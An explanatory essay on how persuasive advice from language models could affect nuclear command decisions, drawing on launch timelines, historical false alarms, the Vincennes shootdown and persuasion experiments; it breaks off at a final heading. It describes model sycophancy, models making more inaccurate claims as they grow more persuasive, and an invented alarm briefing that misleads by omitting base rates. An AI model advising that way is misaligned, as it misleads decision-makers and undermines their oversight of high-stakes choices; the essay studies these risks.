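# Persuasive advice from language models in military decisions, and why it matters for nuclear command

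## How nuclear decisions are made and advised

A language model, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is an AI system trained on text that answers in ordinary language. When asked what to do, it usually makes a recommendation and gives reasons. Military staffs have begun to use these systems, and the models' recommendations may sway commanders. The stakes are highest with nuclear weapons. Several nuclear-armed governments have promised that a human will always decide whether to use them, but the promise does not specify who or what advises that person.

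Nuclear command and control is a head of state's exercise of authority over nuclear weapons through established command lines. The means of exercising it are called NC3, for nuclear command, control and communications. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) says they include facilities, equipment, communications, procedures and people. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) reports that, by some estimates, American NC3 has more than 200 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space.

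In the United States, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. *All the King's Weapons*, from the Federation of American Scientists, traces this rule to a 1948 National Security Council paper. According to the Congressional Research Service, the president may ask senior officers for advice, and they must then carry out whatever order the president gives. Before General John Hyten took over US Strategic Command, the headquarters responsible for the nuclear forces, he told Congress that his job there would be to give advice.

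### Launch on warning, minute by minute

Launch on warning means launching after sensors detect an attack and before the incoming warheads land. *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) gives a detailed public timetable for a hypothetical Russian missile attack, counted in minutes from the Russian launch. Bruce Blair, a Princeton researcher, had been a launch officer for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) and later co-founded a movement to abolish nuclear weapons.

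| Minute | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 | A US infrared satellite detects the missile's hot plume |
| 4 | Warning teams report no, medium or high confidence that a nuclear missile threatens North America |
| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, officers notify the president and dial advisers into a conference |
| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command briefs the president and recommends a response |
| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight |
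| 10–17 | The president deliberates and may consult others |
| 17–20 | The president names an option; the Pentagon war room checks the president's identity and sends the order |
| 20–22 | Crews authenticate the order and unlock the missiles |
| 22–27 | US ICBMs leave their silos |
| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to detonate |

The president has only seven minutes to decide because the other steps use the rest of the available time. Incoming warheads may start to land at minute 27. Before then, the war room needs about three minutes, the crews need two, and the missiles need five to leave their silos, so the president must decide by minute 17. A 1975 RAND report, among the records that the National Security Archive (2019) published, roughly supports the end of this schedule. It put Minuteman missiles at high altitude about seven minutes after a presidential decision.

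Missile flight times are not seriously disputed. Blair (2018), in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, gave 30 minutes for a missile from the other side of the world and 15 for one from a forward-stationed submarine. Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, gives 15 to 30 minutes of warning for intercontinental attacks. The time available for a decision is less certain. Blair put it at roughly six minutes in an interview, Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Bruce Blair on a Nuclear Debate*, and at most ten in The Japan Times (2017), so both estimates come from the same person. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study required by Congress, describes the worst case as "a limited number of minutes", which is consistent with either estimate.

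US early-warning systems track possible launches with semi-automated technology but rely on human operators to interpret the result, according to Agahi (2026) in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*. Chambers and colleagues describe the checks that follow. Analysts weigh the data against the international situation. Two independent sources that rely on different physics, such as an infrared satellite and a radar, must agree before an attack counts as a viable threat. A conference then compares the evidence.

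That is hard to reconcile with Blair's timetable, in which the president hears a recommendation at minute 9 or 10, before the ground radars pick up the missiles. Blair also reported that officers now try to start the process sooner, sometimes before a missile has left the ground, to gain time. The first advice then rests on weaker evidence.

The conference is a call on secure lines. Hays describes a series of scripted conferences, starting with sessions to assess the warning data and ending with one to oversee the order. The call is supposed to include the secretaries of defense and state, the national security adviser, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the regional commanders. Blair wrote that some of them fail to join in time, and that those who do join only listen unless the president asks for their views. In some exercises and real incidents no adviser joined, which left the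 president alone with the head of Strategic Command. That officer describes the threat, explains the options and their consequences (mainly civilian casualties in Russia) and makes a recommendation.

The options come from the "football", a satchel that a military aide keeps near the president. It holds the war plans and a one-page graphic of the major choices. A president could ask for something else, but Blair estimated that a new option would take hours or days to prepare, compared with minutes for an existing one. Under launch on warning, the president is therefore in effect limited to options that planners prepared before the crisis.

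Once the president has chosen, officers in the war room ask for a code from a card known as the "biscuit" and send an order shorter than a tweet. The secretary of defense does not have to confirm it. Officers on the call can try to talk the president out of a choice that is plainly illegal or misguided. Two heads of Strategic Command have said that they would refuse an illegal order, but Blair had little faith in that safeguard. Short of refusing, anyone other than the president can influence the decision only through persuasion.

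### When there is more time

Most crises would give leaders more than minutes to decide. Shanahan contrasts launch on warning, which allows only minutes, with situations in which leaders have days or weeks. A president considering using nuclear weapons first could, in Blair's account, go through a long process of planning and regular briefings, although an attack that seemed imminent might shorten that process to minutes.

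In a slow crisis the main forum would probably be the National Security Council, the White House body that brings departments together on foreign and defence policy. Chambers and colleagues describe a circular process in which officials assess the situation, draft courses of action, learn more and redraft. Strategic Command and the regional commands adapt existing plans to the president's guidance, while intelligence agencies and field headquarters send in reports. The president may also skip the formal meetings and talk to a few trusted people.

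Many people contribute to advice of this kind, and much of it reaches the president as one person's summary of another's paper. There is time to check doubtful claims, but there are also more points at which they can enter, and the president may not know who wrote the sentence that proved decisive.

Chambers and colleagues found that the military units that run NC3 rehearse often, but that most of the people likely to join the deliberations have had minimal exposure to them. Senior officials with broad responsibilities have put little emphasis on such training since the Cold War. A cabinet secretary new to the subject will presumably rely on the specialist in the room.

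The detailed evidence on briefings is American. For other nuclear states, public sources describe who holds authority better than how those leaders are briefed. Russia, like the United States, has a vast, old system under a single decision-maker, according to Saltini and colleagues, and China has a simpler, newer one. India's prime minister chairs a Political Council, supported by an Executive Council. Pakistan's prime minister leads a National Command Authority, and the military-run Strategic Plans Division is the working authority on nuclear matters. British prime ministers write letters telling submarine captains what to do if all communications fail, Hays notes. The Soviet Union first demonstrated that it could launch an ICBM on warning in 1982 and had held exercises in launching sizeable forces by 1988, according to Ford's *Playing for Time on the Edge of the Apocalypse* (2010).

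### How human advisers press a president

Blair thought the American procedure pushed presidents toward launching as well as informing them. In some high-threat situations, he wrote, the head of Strategic Command may have to brief the president in as little as 30 seconds, and the president then comes under pressure to decide within six minutes, while everyone down the chain of command expects a launch. He called this "jamming" the president. He quoted General Lee Butler, a former head of the strategic forces, who described a system "structured to drive the president invariably toward a decision to launch under attack". Butler was talking about the Cold War, but Blair maintained in 2018 that jamming was still the norm in exercises, even though President Obama had told the Pentagon to rely less on launch on warning.

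According to the same article, Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, told Blair about the night in 1979 when a false alarm reported an all-out Soviet attack. He worried most about how to convince a groggy president that the attack was real and called for an immediate nuclear response. The first call had reported 220 missiles, and a second raised the number to 2,200. Another call ended the alarm as he prepared to ring Carter. He had been getting ready to argue in good faith for a launch, based on a faulty report.

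Others reject the view that the process pushes a president into launching. Chambers and colleagues write that a nuclear launch is possible but "not the presumptive outcome", and that a president can always wait. They say successive administrations have had a policy of not relying on launch on warning. Because submarines on patrol would survive a first strike, they argue, the pressure to fire ICBMs before losing them would be high only in a massive attack that looked likely to succeed, which they consider extremely unlikely. Ford, a former US arms-control official, argues that a state can keep the option of launching on warning without having a policy of doing so. The Council on Foreign Relations summarises the defenders' case in much the same way.

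This dispute is partly about words. Records published by the National Security Archive show that planners under Carter and Reagan wrote launch on warning into the main war plan and official employment policy. That goes further than Ford's wording suggests, though including an option in a plan does not oblige anyone to use it. The US government is deliberately vague about the matter, and Hays finds it unclear whether US plans are mainly for launching on warning, after the first detonations, or after riding out the whole attack.

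The two sides are closer than they sound on the briefing, which is the disagreement that matters here. Chambers and colleagues report that the tone of the conference scripts has become more conversational and "less interrogative", and that training dwells less on an all-out attack. They also recommend that the procedure should not pressure a president into a decision, which makes sense only if a procedure can do so. It is hard to judge from outside whether the new scripts removed the pressure Blair described, because he gave no source for the 30-second briefing and Chambers and colleagues describe the changes in general terms. Both sides also had a stake. Blair wanted to end launch on warning, while the study was written for the Defense Department and recommends keeping the ability to launch promptly.

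Experiments with stand-in presidents offer some independent evidence. Between September and December 2021, according to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, Sharon Weiner and Moritz Kütt ran a virtual-reality simulation called The Nuclear Biscuit with Princeton students and Washington policy professionals. The player receives reports of an attack, talks to advisers and has to respond under time pressure. Kütt said that the great majority chose one of the three options offered and very few declined to respond, according to *'15 minutes to save the world'*, a Guardian report reposted by the International Society for Presence Research. Weiner and Kütt concluded that their results cast doubt on the assumption that a president would decide rationally under attack.

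Kütt's tally cannot by itself separate the effect of the options offered from the effect of the apparent attack. A comparison that varies the options comes closer. *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*, from The Arithmetic of Compassion, reports that many people choose "no launch" when researchers list it, and that most choose some form of retaliation when it is left out, even if they are deeply uneasy about it. These were ordinary citizens answering a hypothetical question, and a president with military advisers might behave differently. Still, whoever draws up the list can influence the choice without arguing for any option.

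### Adding a machine to the advisers

A machine could serve in this process as a decision-support system, which informs or recommends while a person makes the decision. Saltini and colleagues explain that in NC3 such systems combine sensor data, intelligence reports and messages so that commanders can compare courses of action. They do not have to use a language model. In 2019 Chambers and colleagues reported that the Air Force was leading work on a decision-support system meant to give the president a better picture of a nuclear crisis than a voice on a conference line can.

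Officials usually answer worries about such tools with the phrase "human in the loop", a rule or design under which a person must approve an action before it happens. This guarantees an approval, but how much thought goes into it depends on the person, who may trust the machine too much or too little. Automation bias is relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. Shanahan expects it to be worst in a crisis, when time is short and the facts are unclear. Algorithm aversion is rejecting a machine's output even though it is at least as reliable as the alternative. An officer with automation bias might accept a false warning, and one with algorithm aversion might ignore a correct report that the warning was false.

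Both can happen with a human firmly in the loop. If a human always decides, how much can the adviser move that human?

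## How advice in prose differs from alarms, displays and menus

For most of the nuclear age, machines gave commanders counts, codes, scores and lists. A language model gives advice in prose and includes reasons for it. The older outputs also misled people, but their form sometimes made the errors easier to catch.

### False alarms in 1979, 1980 and 1983

NORAD, the North American Aerospace Defense Command, is the US-Canadian command that assesses missile warnings. On 9 November 1979 its screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching, according to the National Security Archive. NORAD was testing software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulation somehow passed into the live display. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake, which the Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls a distortion. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote that months of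 tests had failed to reproduce the fault.

Ten fighters took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, without the president on board. Real missiles would also have shown up on the warning satellites, but after six minutes the satellite data had not confirmed any, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists.

The false alarms of 1980 began with a test signal that NORAD constantly sent to the other command posts. The signal had the format of a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a Senate inquiry, traced the fault to a chip that randomly replaced some of those zeros with 2s. *False Missile Alert* (US Department of Defense, 1980), a memo from the defense secretary to President Carter, lists the results. On 3 June, Strategic Air Command, the bomber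 and missile headquarters, saw warnings of 2 missiles, then 200, and after six minutes 2,020. The Pentagon's screen showed nothing for twelve minutes, then 200 missiles, and then 220 that had supposedly all landed already.

Bomber crews started their engines, but within minutes every command post had concluded that the data were false. Hart and Goldwater write that the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and different posts were receiving different numbers. According to the memo, the sensor readings were on the same boards as the computer's totals, so duty officers could see the mismatch from the start.

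On the night Brzezinski heard of 220 missiles and then 2,200, he had no such board, only another person's summary of the warning. The National Security Archive dates that night to November 1979, while Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980. The numbers fit June better because they contain only 2s and 0s, although one retelling gives the first figure as 250.

Accounts differ on how close the June alarms came to disaster. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, says the false messages "nearly caused an international crisis". Hart and Goldwater deny that the United States was close to nuclear war. Their position is well supported on the launch decision itself, since no one convened the conference that would have brought in the president. The defense secretary worried instead that repeated false alarms would lead people to ignore a real one.

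In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles. *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (Messmer, 2025) recounts that the duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, thought the United States was unlikely to attack with only five missiles and knew that the system was new and relatively untested. He judged the alarm false and did not report an attack. The system had mistaken sunlight passing through clouds for missiles. It reported the missiles without explaining why an attacker might begin with five, and Petrov could compare that report with what he knew about nuclear strategy.

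### A score built from indicators

The Soviet intelligence programme RYAN looked for preparations for a nuclear attack. A major American source on it is a top-secret 1990 study by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. The National Security Archive obtained the study after a 12-year fight, according to The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015).

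The board's study describes a computer model that used about 40,000 weighted items of data to rate Soviet power on a scale that set American power at 100. Its designers considered 60 safe, and by 1984 the score had fallen to 45. Soviet intelligence officers abroad also watched for signs such as lights burning late in ministries. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, later said his colleagues sent alarming reports they did not believe, because Moscow had asked for them.

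A Soviet leader who received RYAN's score could not compare it with a radar track, and would have struggled to question the thousands of weights behind it. The score also rested partly on reports whose writers doubted them. No attack order followed, and historians still argue about how seriously the leadership took the programme. Numbers are not necessarily easier to check than prose, because a score can hide as many judgements as a paragraph.

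### The Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard (*Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*, Los Angeles Times). The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf at the time and carried Aegis, then the most advanced naval radar and combat system.

The downing of Iran Air Flight 655 has become a standard example of algorithm aversion. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, write that Aegis "correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner" and that the crew rejected this output. But Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that Aegis could not identify types of aircraft, in a review included in the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988).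 Aegis measured course, speed and altitude and recorded the code from the aircraft's transponder. It correctly showed a steady climb and a civilian code, but someone still had to conclude from those data that the aircraft was an airliner.

The crew had concluded early on that the airliner was an F-14 fighter. One operator had announced an F-14 after reading transponder codes on a separate device, which was still set to the area around the airport and probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground there. When the airliner was about 15 miles away, another crew member began reporting that it was descending, and by the end he was yelling. The officer who advised the captain on air threats had the true, rising altitude on his console, but he passed the report on without checking the altitude. "I had no reason to doubt them," he said of his colleagues.

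The captain was watching a large screen that could not display altitude. He decided to fire less than four minutes after he first heard of the aircraft. The airliner was then at nearly 13,000 feet and still climbing.

The inquiry found that the captain of the Vincennes received correct altitudes until the airliner was about 15 miles away. After that, people he trusted told him that it was descending, and nobody checked the true reading on his adviser's console. Because the crew did not consider the machine's reading and then reject it, the case illustrates the power of confident advice better than it illustrates distrust in machines.

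The reviewers disagreed about how much the false report mattered. Crowe thought it unlikely to have settled the decision, while General George Crist, who headed the regional command, thought it "may have been pivotal". *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a Navy history, adds another possible cause. The captain asked about the aircraft by its old track number, 4474, which the computer had since reassigned to a US Navy jet. He was told, accurately, that track 4474 was descending. The 1988 inquiry does not list this among its explanations, but its timeline shows an operator calling up 4474 about two minutes before the launch, when that number belonged to an aircraft 110 miles away.

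Cox also writes that the captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, correctly judged the contact to be an airliner. He kept this to himself because he assumed the Vincennes, with its better radar, had a clearer picture.

### What a language model adds

The table compares these tools with a human staff officer and a language model.

| Property | Alarm, display or menu | Staff officer | Language model |
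|---|---|---|---|
| Gives reasons | No | Yes | Yes, at any length |
| Answers objections | No | Yes | Yes, for as long as anyone asks |
| Adapts to the reader | Barely | Yes, from acquaintance | Yes, from the request and whatever it contains about the reader |
| Speaks on any question | No | Mostly within a specialty | Yes |
| Words the same case differently each time | Not when working properly | Somewhat | Often |
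| Can sound equally sure when right and wrong | Yes, but with no argument attached | Yes, though colleagues know the officer's record | Yes |

Presidents have always had advisers who give reasons, answer objections and shape a briefing to suit the listener. Machines can now do this too, which changes the user's task. Petrov had to work out for himself what an alarm showing five missiles might mean, and in doing so he found the flaw in it. A language model can interpret an alarm for its user and defend that interpretation if the user objects. Experiments are needed to find out whether such reasons help people judge advice or simply make them accept it.

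Advice that adapts to the reader risks sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with what its user appears to believe or want. An ambitious colonel may do the same, but a president can check the advice with a second colonel. If two aides ask the same model the same leading question, they may get matching answers that look like independent confirmation.

A language model can give advice on a wider range of subjects than an alarm, display or menu. A radar officer asked about a foreign leader's motives can say the question is for someone else, but a language model will usually answer it in the same tone it uses for radar. It can also describe an option that is not on the printed menu of war plans and that nobody has prepared. That option may read as well as the prepared ones, even though planners would need hours or days to make it executable.

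A language model builds its text piece by piece and usually picks each piece partly at random from the likely candidates, so the same question can produce different sentences and sometimes different advice. Engineers can reduce the randomness, but a small change in the question may still change the answer. Messmer similarly contrasts rule-based systems, which repeat their decisions, with neural networks, which may not. In a warning system, this variation would remove a useful check. In June 1980 the command posts became suspicious because their numbers differed. If each post had received a paragraph from a language model, differences between the paragraphs would have been normal.

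The most serious difference may be that a model's errors tend to look reasonable. Kahn and colleagues note that AI errors often appear as "plausible but false outputs rather than obvious failures". A count of 220 missiles that have all landed, with no explosions, is an obvious failure. A language model asked to summarise the June data could have described 2, 200 and 2,020 as a small opening salvo followed by a mass launch, removing the absurdity that revealed the fault. It could also have pointed out that the sensors were blank and the numbers were all 2s and 0s, which would have ended the alarm sooner. Both outcomes are guesses, but they would be easy to test.

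### One alarm, written twice

An example with invented numbers shows what prose can leave out. Suppose a warning system raises an alarm tonight. The chance of a missile attack on any given night is 1 in 10,000. The system detects 99% of real attacks and raises a false alarm on 1 in 1,000 nights without an attack.

Imagine ten million such nights. An attack comes on 1,000 of them, and the system catches 990. On the other 9,999,000 nights it raises 9,999 false alarms. Of the 10,989 alarms in total, 990 are real:

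990 ÷ (990 + 9,999) ≈ 0.09

After the alarm, the chance of an attack is therefore about 9%. That is 900 times the chance before the alarm, but the alarm is still ten times more likely to be false than true. Many people would guess close to 99%, because they confuse the chance of an alarm given an attack with the chance of an attack given an alarm.

As a score, the alarm might look like this:

> Missile attack: 9%. Source: one satellite. Radar: no data yet.

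As a persuasive paragraph, it might look like this:

> A satellite system that detects 99% of real attacks has reported missile launches against the United States. The report follows two weeks of rising tension, in which the adversary dispersed its mobile missiles and sent submarines to sea. These are the steps a state would take before striking first. The adversary's leaders believe that delay favours us. Waiting for radar to confirm the launches would use up minutes in which our land-based missiles could still escape. We recommend preparing to launch now.

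The paragraph's numbers are correct, but it gives the detection rate without the false-alarm rate or the rarity of attacks. A reader needs all three to work out the 9%.

The tension and the submarines are harder to assess. They may be real evidence, and the score does not include them, but the paragraph does not show how much they matter. For the alarm to mean an even chance of attack, the crisis would have to have raised the nightly risk about tenfold, to 1 in 1,000. For a 90% chance, the increase would have to be about ninetyfold. A reader could dispute those figures if the paragraph gave them, and might also ask how often the adversary disperses missiles and sends out submarines for an exercise.

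The paragraph also presents the radar check as a delay, although it is the most valuable information still to come. Acting before the radar reports would mean acting on a 9% chance of an attack. Suppose the radar has the same error rates as the satellite system, and its errors are independent of the satellite system's. If the radar also reports an attack, the chance rises to about 99%. If it should have seen the missiles by now and has not, the chance falls to about 0.1%.

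Alarms in practice have been far less reliable than this one. Hart and Goldwater counted 147 conferences that officers called to evaluate possible threats to North America, 78 in 1979 and 69 in the first half of 1980. None involved an attack. The officers who ran them knew from experience how rarely an alarm meant an attack, but a reader won't learn this from a paragraph about a single night unless its author includes it.

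A human could have written the same paragraph, and a language model with suitable instructions could state the 9% and explain it. But prose lets an author omit a number without leaving a visible gap, whereas an empty field on a display is obvious.

### Why a coherent story seems likelier

The paragraph has another advantage over the score, which is that it tells a story. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman studied the effect of such stories on judgement in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). They began from a basic rule of probability, that two things together can never be more likely than either one alone:

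P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

In Tversky and Kahneman's best-known experiment, students read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared about discrimination. They then judged whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose the second, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. The added detail made the description fit Linda better, even though it made the description less probable.

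They also tested 115 people at a forecasting conference in 1982, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then suspend relations. The first group's average estimate was 0.14% and the second's was 0.47%. The longer scenario seemed more than three times as likely as one of its own parts, apparently because the invasion provided a cause for the suspension.

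Because different people judged the two scenarios, no single forecaster broke the rule. But a leader in a briefing is in a similar position, hearing one detailed account without a shorter version to compare it with. Critics such as the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer have argued that people in these experiments often take "probable" to mean "plausible", which would make the error partly one of language. The problem remains if a president listening to a briefing takes the word the same way.

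Some details in a briefing are free of this error because they are observations. If the adversary's submarines really have left port, for example, that may properly raise the estimate. The claim that its leaders "believe that delay favours us" is a guess, and adding it makes the whole account more convincing but less likely to be true. The paragraph above states both kinds of claim in the same flat style.

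The Vincennes crew had such a story. Intelligence had warned of an attack around the Fourth of July, Iranian F-14s had recently moved to the airport, and a battle was under way, all of which fit with a diving fighter. Medical officers who advised the inquiry suggested that the crew may have experienced "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress unconsciously distort new data to match what they expect. They offered this only as a possibility because nobody could test it afterwards.

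Tversky and Kahneman found that the wording of a question can weaken the effect. In a problem about a health survey, 65% of people broke the rule when asked for percentages, but only 25% did when asked how many of 100 people fitted each description. For the invented alarm, the equivalent question is how many of 100 such alarms would be real, and the answer is nine.

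## How far language models change people's minds

A short written conversation with a language model typically moves people's political opinions by about ten points on a 100-point scale. In a recent set of experiments, champion debaters could not match that. It is less clear whether people also act differently afterwards. Most participants in this research are paid volunteers who discuss politics, quiz questions or charity, which limits how far the findings apply to commanders.

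### How researchers measure persuasion

In a typical experiment, people rate how far they agree with a statement, such as a proposed policy, on a scale from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigns them to one of two groups. The treatment group chats with a model instructed to argue for the statement, while the control group chats with a model about something unrelated. Everyone then rates the statement again.

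Persuasive effect = average final rating in the treatment group − average final rating in the control group

Suppose both groups start at an average of 40, the treatment group ends at 52 and the control group ends at 42. The treatment group rose by 12 percentage points, but the control group rose by two without any persuasion, so the effect is 10 points. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in every other respect, so the researchers can attribute this difference to the conversation.

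An average effect of 10 points might mean that everyone moved by 10, or that one person in five moved by 50 and the rest did not move. Researchers test whether an effect lasts by contacting the same people again weeks or months later.

Some experiments measure choices, such as how many people sign a petition or how much money they give, instead of ratings. Research on advice has its own measure, the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from their first estimate towards the adviser's.

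### What makes a model more persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, in which 19 models argued for positions on 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A model told only to be as persuasive as possible shifted people's views by 8.3 points. The researchers then varied the models and their instructions to see what affected persuasion.

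| Change | Points added |
|---|---|
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.5 |
| Choosing each reply with a model that predicts persuasion (small and large open models) | 2.3 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Information about the listener | 0.4 |

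Model size affected persuasiveness less than post-training, the training that comes after a model has learned from a large body of text and that shapes how it answers. The two versions of GPT-4o had similar estimated sizes but different post-training, and the gap in persuasiveness between them was larger than the gain Hackenburg and colleagues would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

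The researchers also trained a separate model to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn, an open model wrote at least 12 replies, and the researchers sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1-8B, a small model that anyone can download, from about 6 points to 9, which matched the older GPT-4o. The same method added only about 0.6 points to the effect of the leading commercial models. A military buyer therefore cannot judge a model's persuasiveness by its size, and a developer can make a small model persuasive at modest cost.

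Several instructions based on theories of persuasion made language models less persuasive than simply asking them to persuade. These included instructions to use moral reframing, which fits an argument to the listener's values, and deep canvassing, in which campaigners hold long, sympathetic conversations.

There is only weak evidence that models persuade people better by tailoring arguments to them, though many people have worried about such tailoring. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either GPT-4 or another person. Some opponents received six facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these facts, participants' odds of moving towards their opponent's view were 81% higher than when they debated a human who lacked them. When GPT-4 didn't have the facts, the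 odds were 22% higher, a difference that could have been chance.

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, withdrew the original paper's conclusion that the personal facts had made GPT-4 more persuasive. They had found a calculation error, and the corrected difference between GPT-4 with and without the facts fell just short of statistical significance. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

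These studies mostly gave the models a few demographic facts or a short statement of someone's views. A model that had worked with an officer for months might have much more information about them, and the studies do not show how persuasive it could be with that information.

Argyle and colleagues also found no clear advantage for interactive messages, which conflicts with the first row of the table. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that smaller studies have produced different results on this point. The difference matters because, if conversation adds a lot to a model's influence, a staff officer who questions a model for ten minutes is more exposed than a president who reads the resulting paragraph.

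### The trade-off with accuracy

The instruction to use facts worked because it led models to make more claims. Hackenburg and colleagues counted the checkable claims in each conversation and found that each additional one was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect between versions of the experiment, and 75% among models that commercial developers had post-trained.

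The researchers then used a model with web search to check 466,769 of these claims, and compared a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate, but accuracy tended to fall as persuasion rose. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. It was also about 13 percentage points less accurate than the older, less persuasive version.

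Combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training would shift opinions by an estimated 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points among people who disagreed at the start. The models in these conditions made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and 30% of them were inaccurate. That is six or seven inaccurate claims, compared with about one in the average conversation in the experiments.

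False claims do not seem to be what persuades people. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive. The number of false claims also did not predict persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. False claims look more like a by-product of producing many claims quickly.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* that models could persuade people to believe conspiracy theories. Instructing the models to give only accurate information sharply reduced this effect, and later corrections reversed it. One recent model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote the theories.

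A rule requiring accuracy should work best when the model is arguing for a false position, because few true statements support it. In a choice between military options, true facts usually support both sides. The invented alarm paragraph in the previous section would have passed a fact-check because its numbers were all correct, but it left out the most important ones.

### Models against human persuaders

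In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) used questions with verifiable answers to measure whether persuasion left people better or worse informed. Their main experiment had 1,242 participants. Some took a ten-question quiz for money while a chat partner tried to steer them, sometimes towards the right answer and sometimes towards the wrong one. The partner was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned a bonus for succeeding.

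People who took the quiz alone answered 70% of the questions correctly. Accuracy rose to 82% when Claude argued for the right answer and fell to 55% when it argued for the wrong one. Human persuaders had smaller effects, raising accuracy to 78% and lowering it to 62%. A second model, DeepSeek v3, was not significantly more persuasive than humans overall, though it was better at misleading people.

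Claude began the quiz about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders, and its lead shrank by about one point with each question. The decline came mainly from the questions on which it argued for the wrong answer. After people had confidently rejected one of its wrong answers, they followed its later advice 60% of the time, down from 73%. They did not become more sceptical of human persuaders in the same situation. People can therefore learn to distrust a model if they see it fail. A nuclear crisis would offer few chances for this, and people who had received only good advice from a model on routine matters would have seen no failures beforehand.

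Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran a much harder test in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Across four experiments, they collected 18,978 conversations from 6,923 people, who did not know whether they were talking to a human or a model. Three of the experiments measured opinions on ten British policy questions. The models, which included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, shifted people's opinions by about 13 points.

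| Human persuaders | Number of persuaders | Their effect, in points | Models' lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the policy questions themselves, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Many then returned for coaching. They practised against the model, saw how far each of their earlier conversations had shifted someone's opinion, and read what the model would have written in their place. Coaching produced no statistically significant improvement in their results. No individual persuader had an estimated effect above the models' average.

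The models' main advantage appears to have been speed. Debaters wrote replies of 54 words in about 95 seconds, while the models wrote 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers forced the models to write at roughly the debaters' length and pace in one version of the experiment, the models' lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Because the restriction changed both length and delay, it is unclear which mattered more.

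Liu and colleagues suggest a different explanation, that Claude sounded more certain. It used more words such as "completely" and "totally", and people complied more when it did. But the models in the debater experiments used fewer such words than their human rivals and still won. Volume is also the better-supported explanation because the researchers changed it and saw the effect change, whereas the evidence on tone is only correlational.

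Participants in the debater experiments could barely tell true claims from false ones. Whether they felt that a persuader had made things up had almost no relation to the share of the persuader's claims that were false. They also felt that they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones.

Most of the effect faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants in the debater and canvasser experiments again after five to ten months, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Hackenburg and colleagues had found in 2025 that between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month.

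### From opinions to actions

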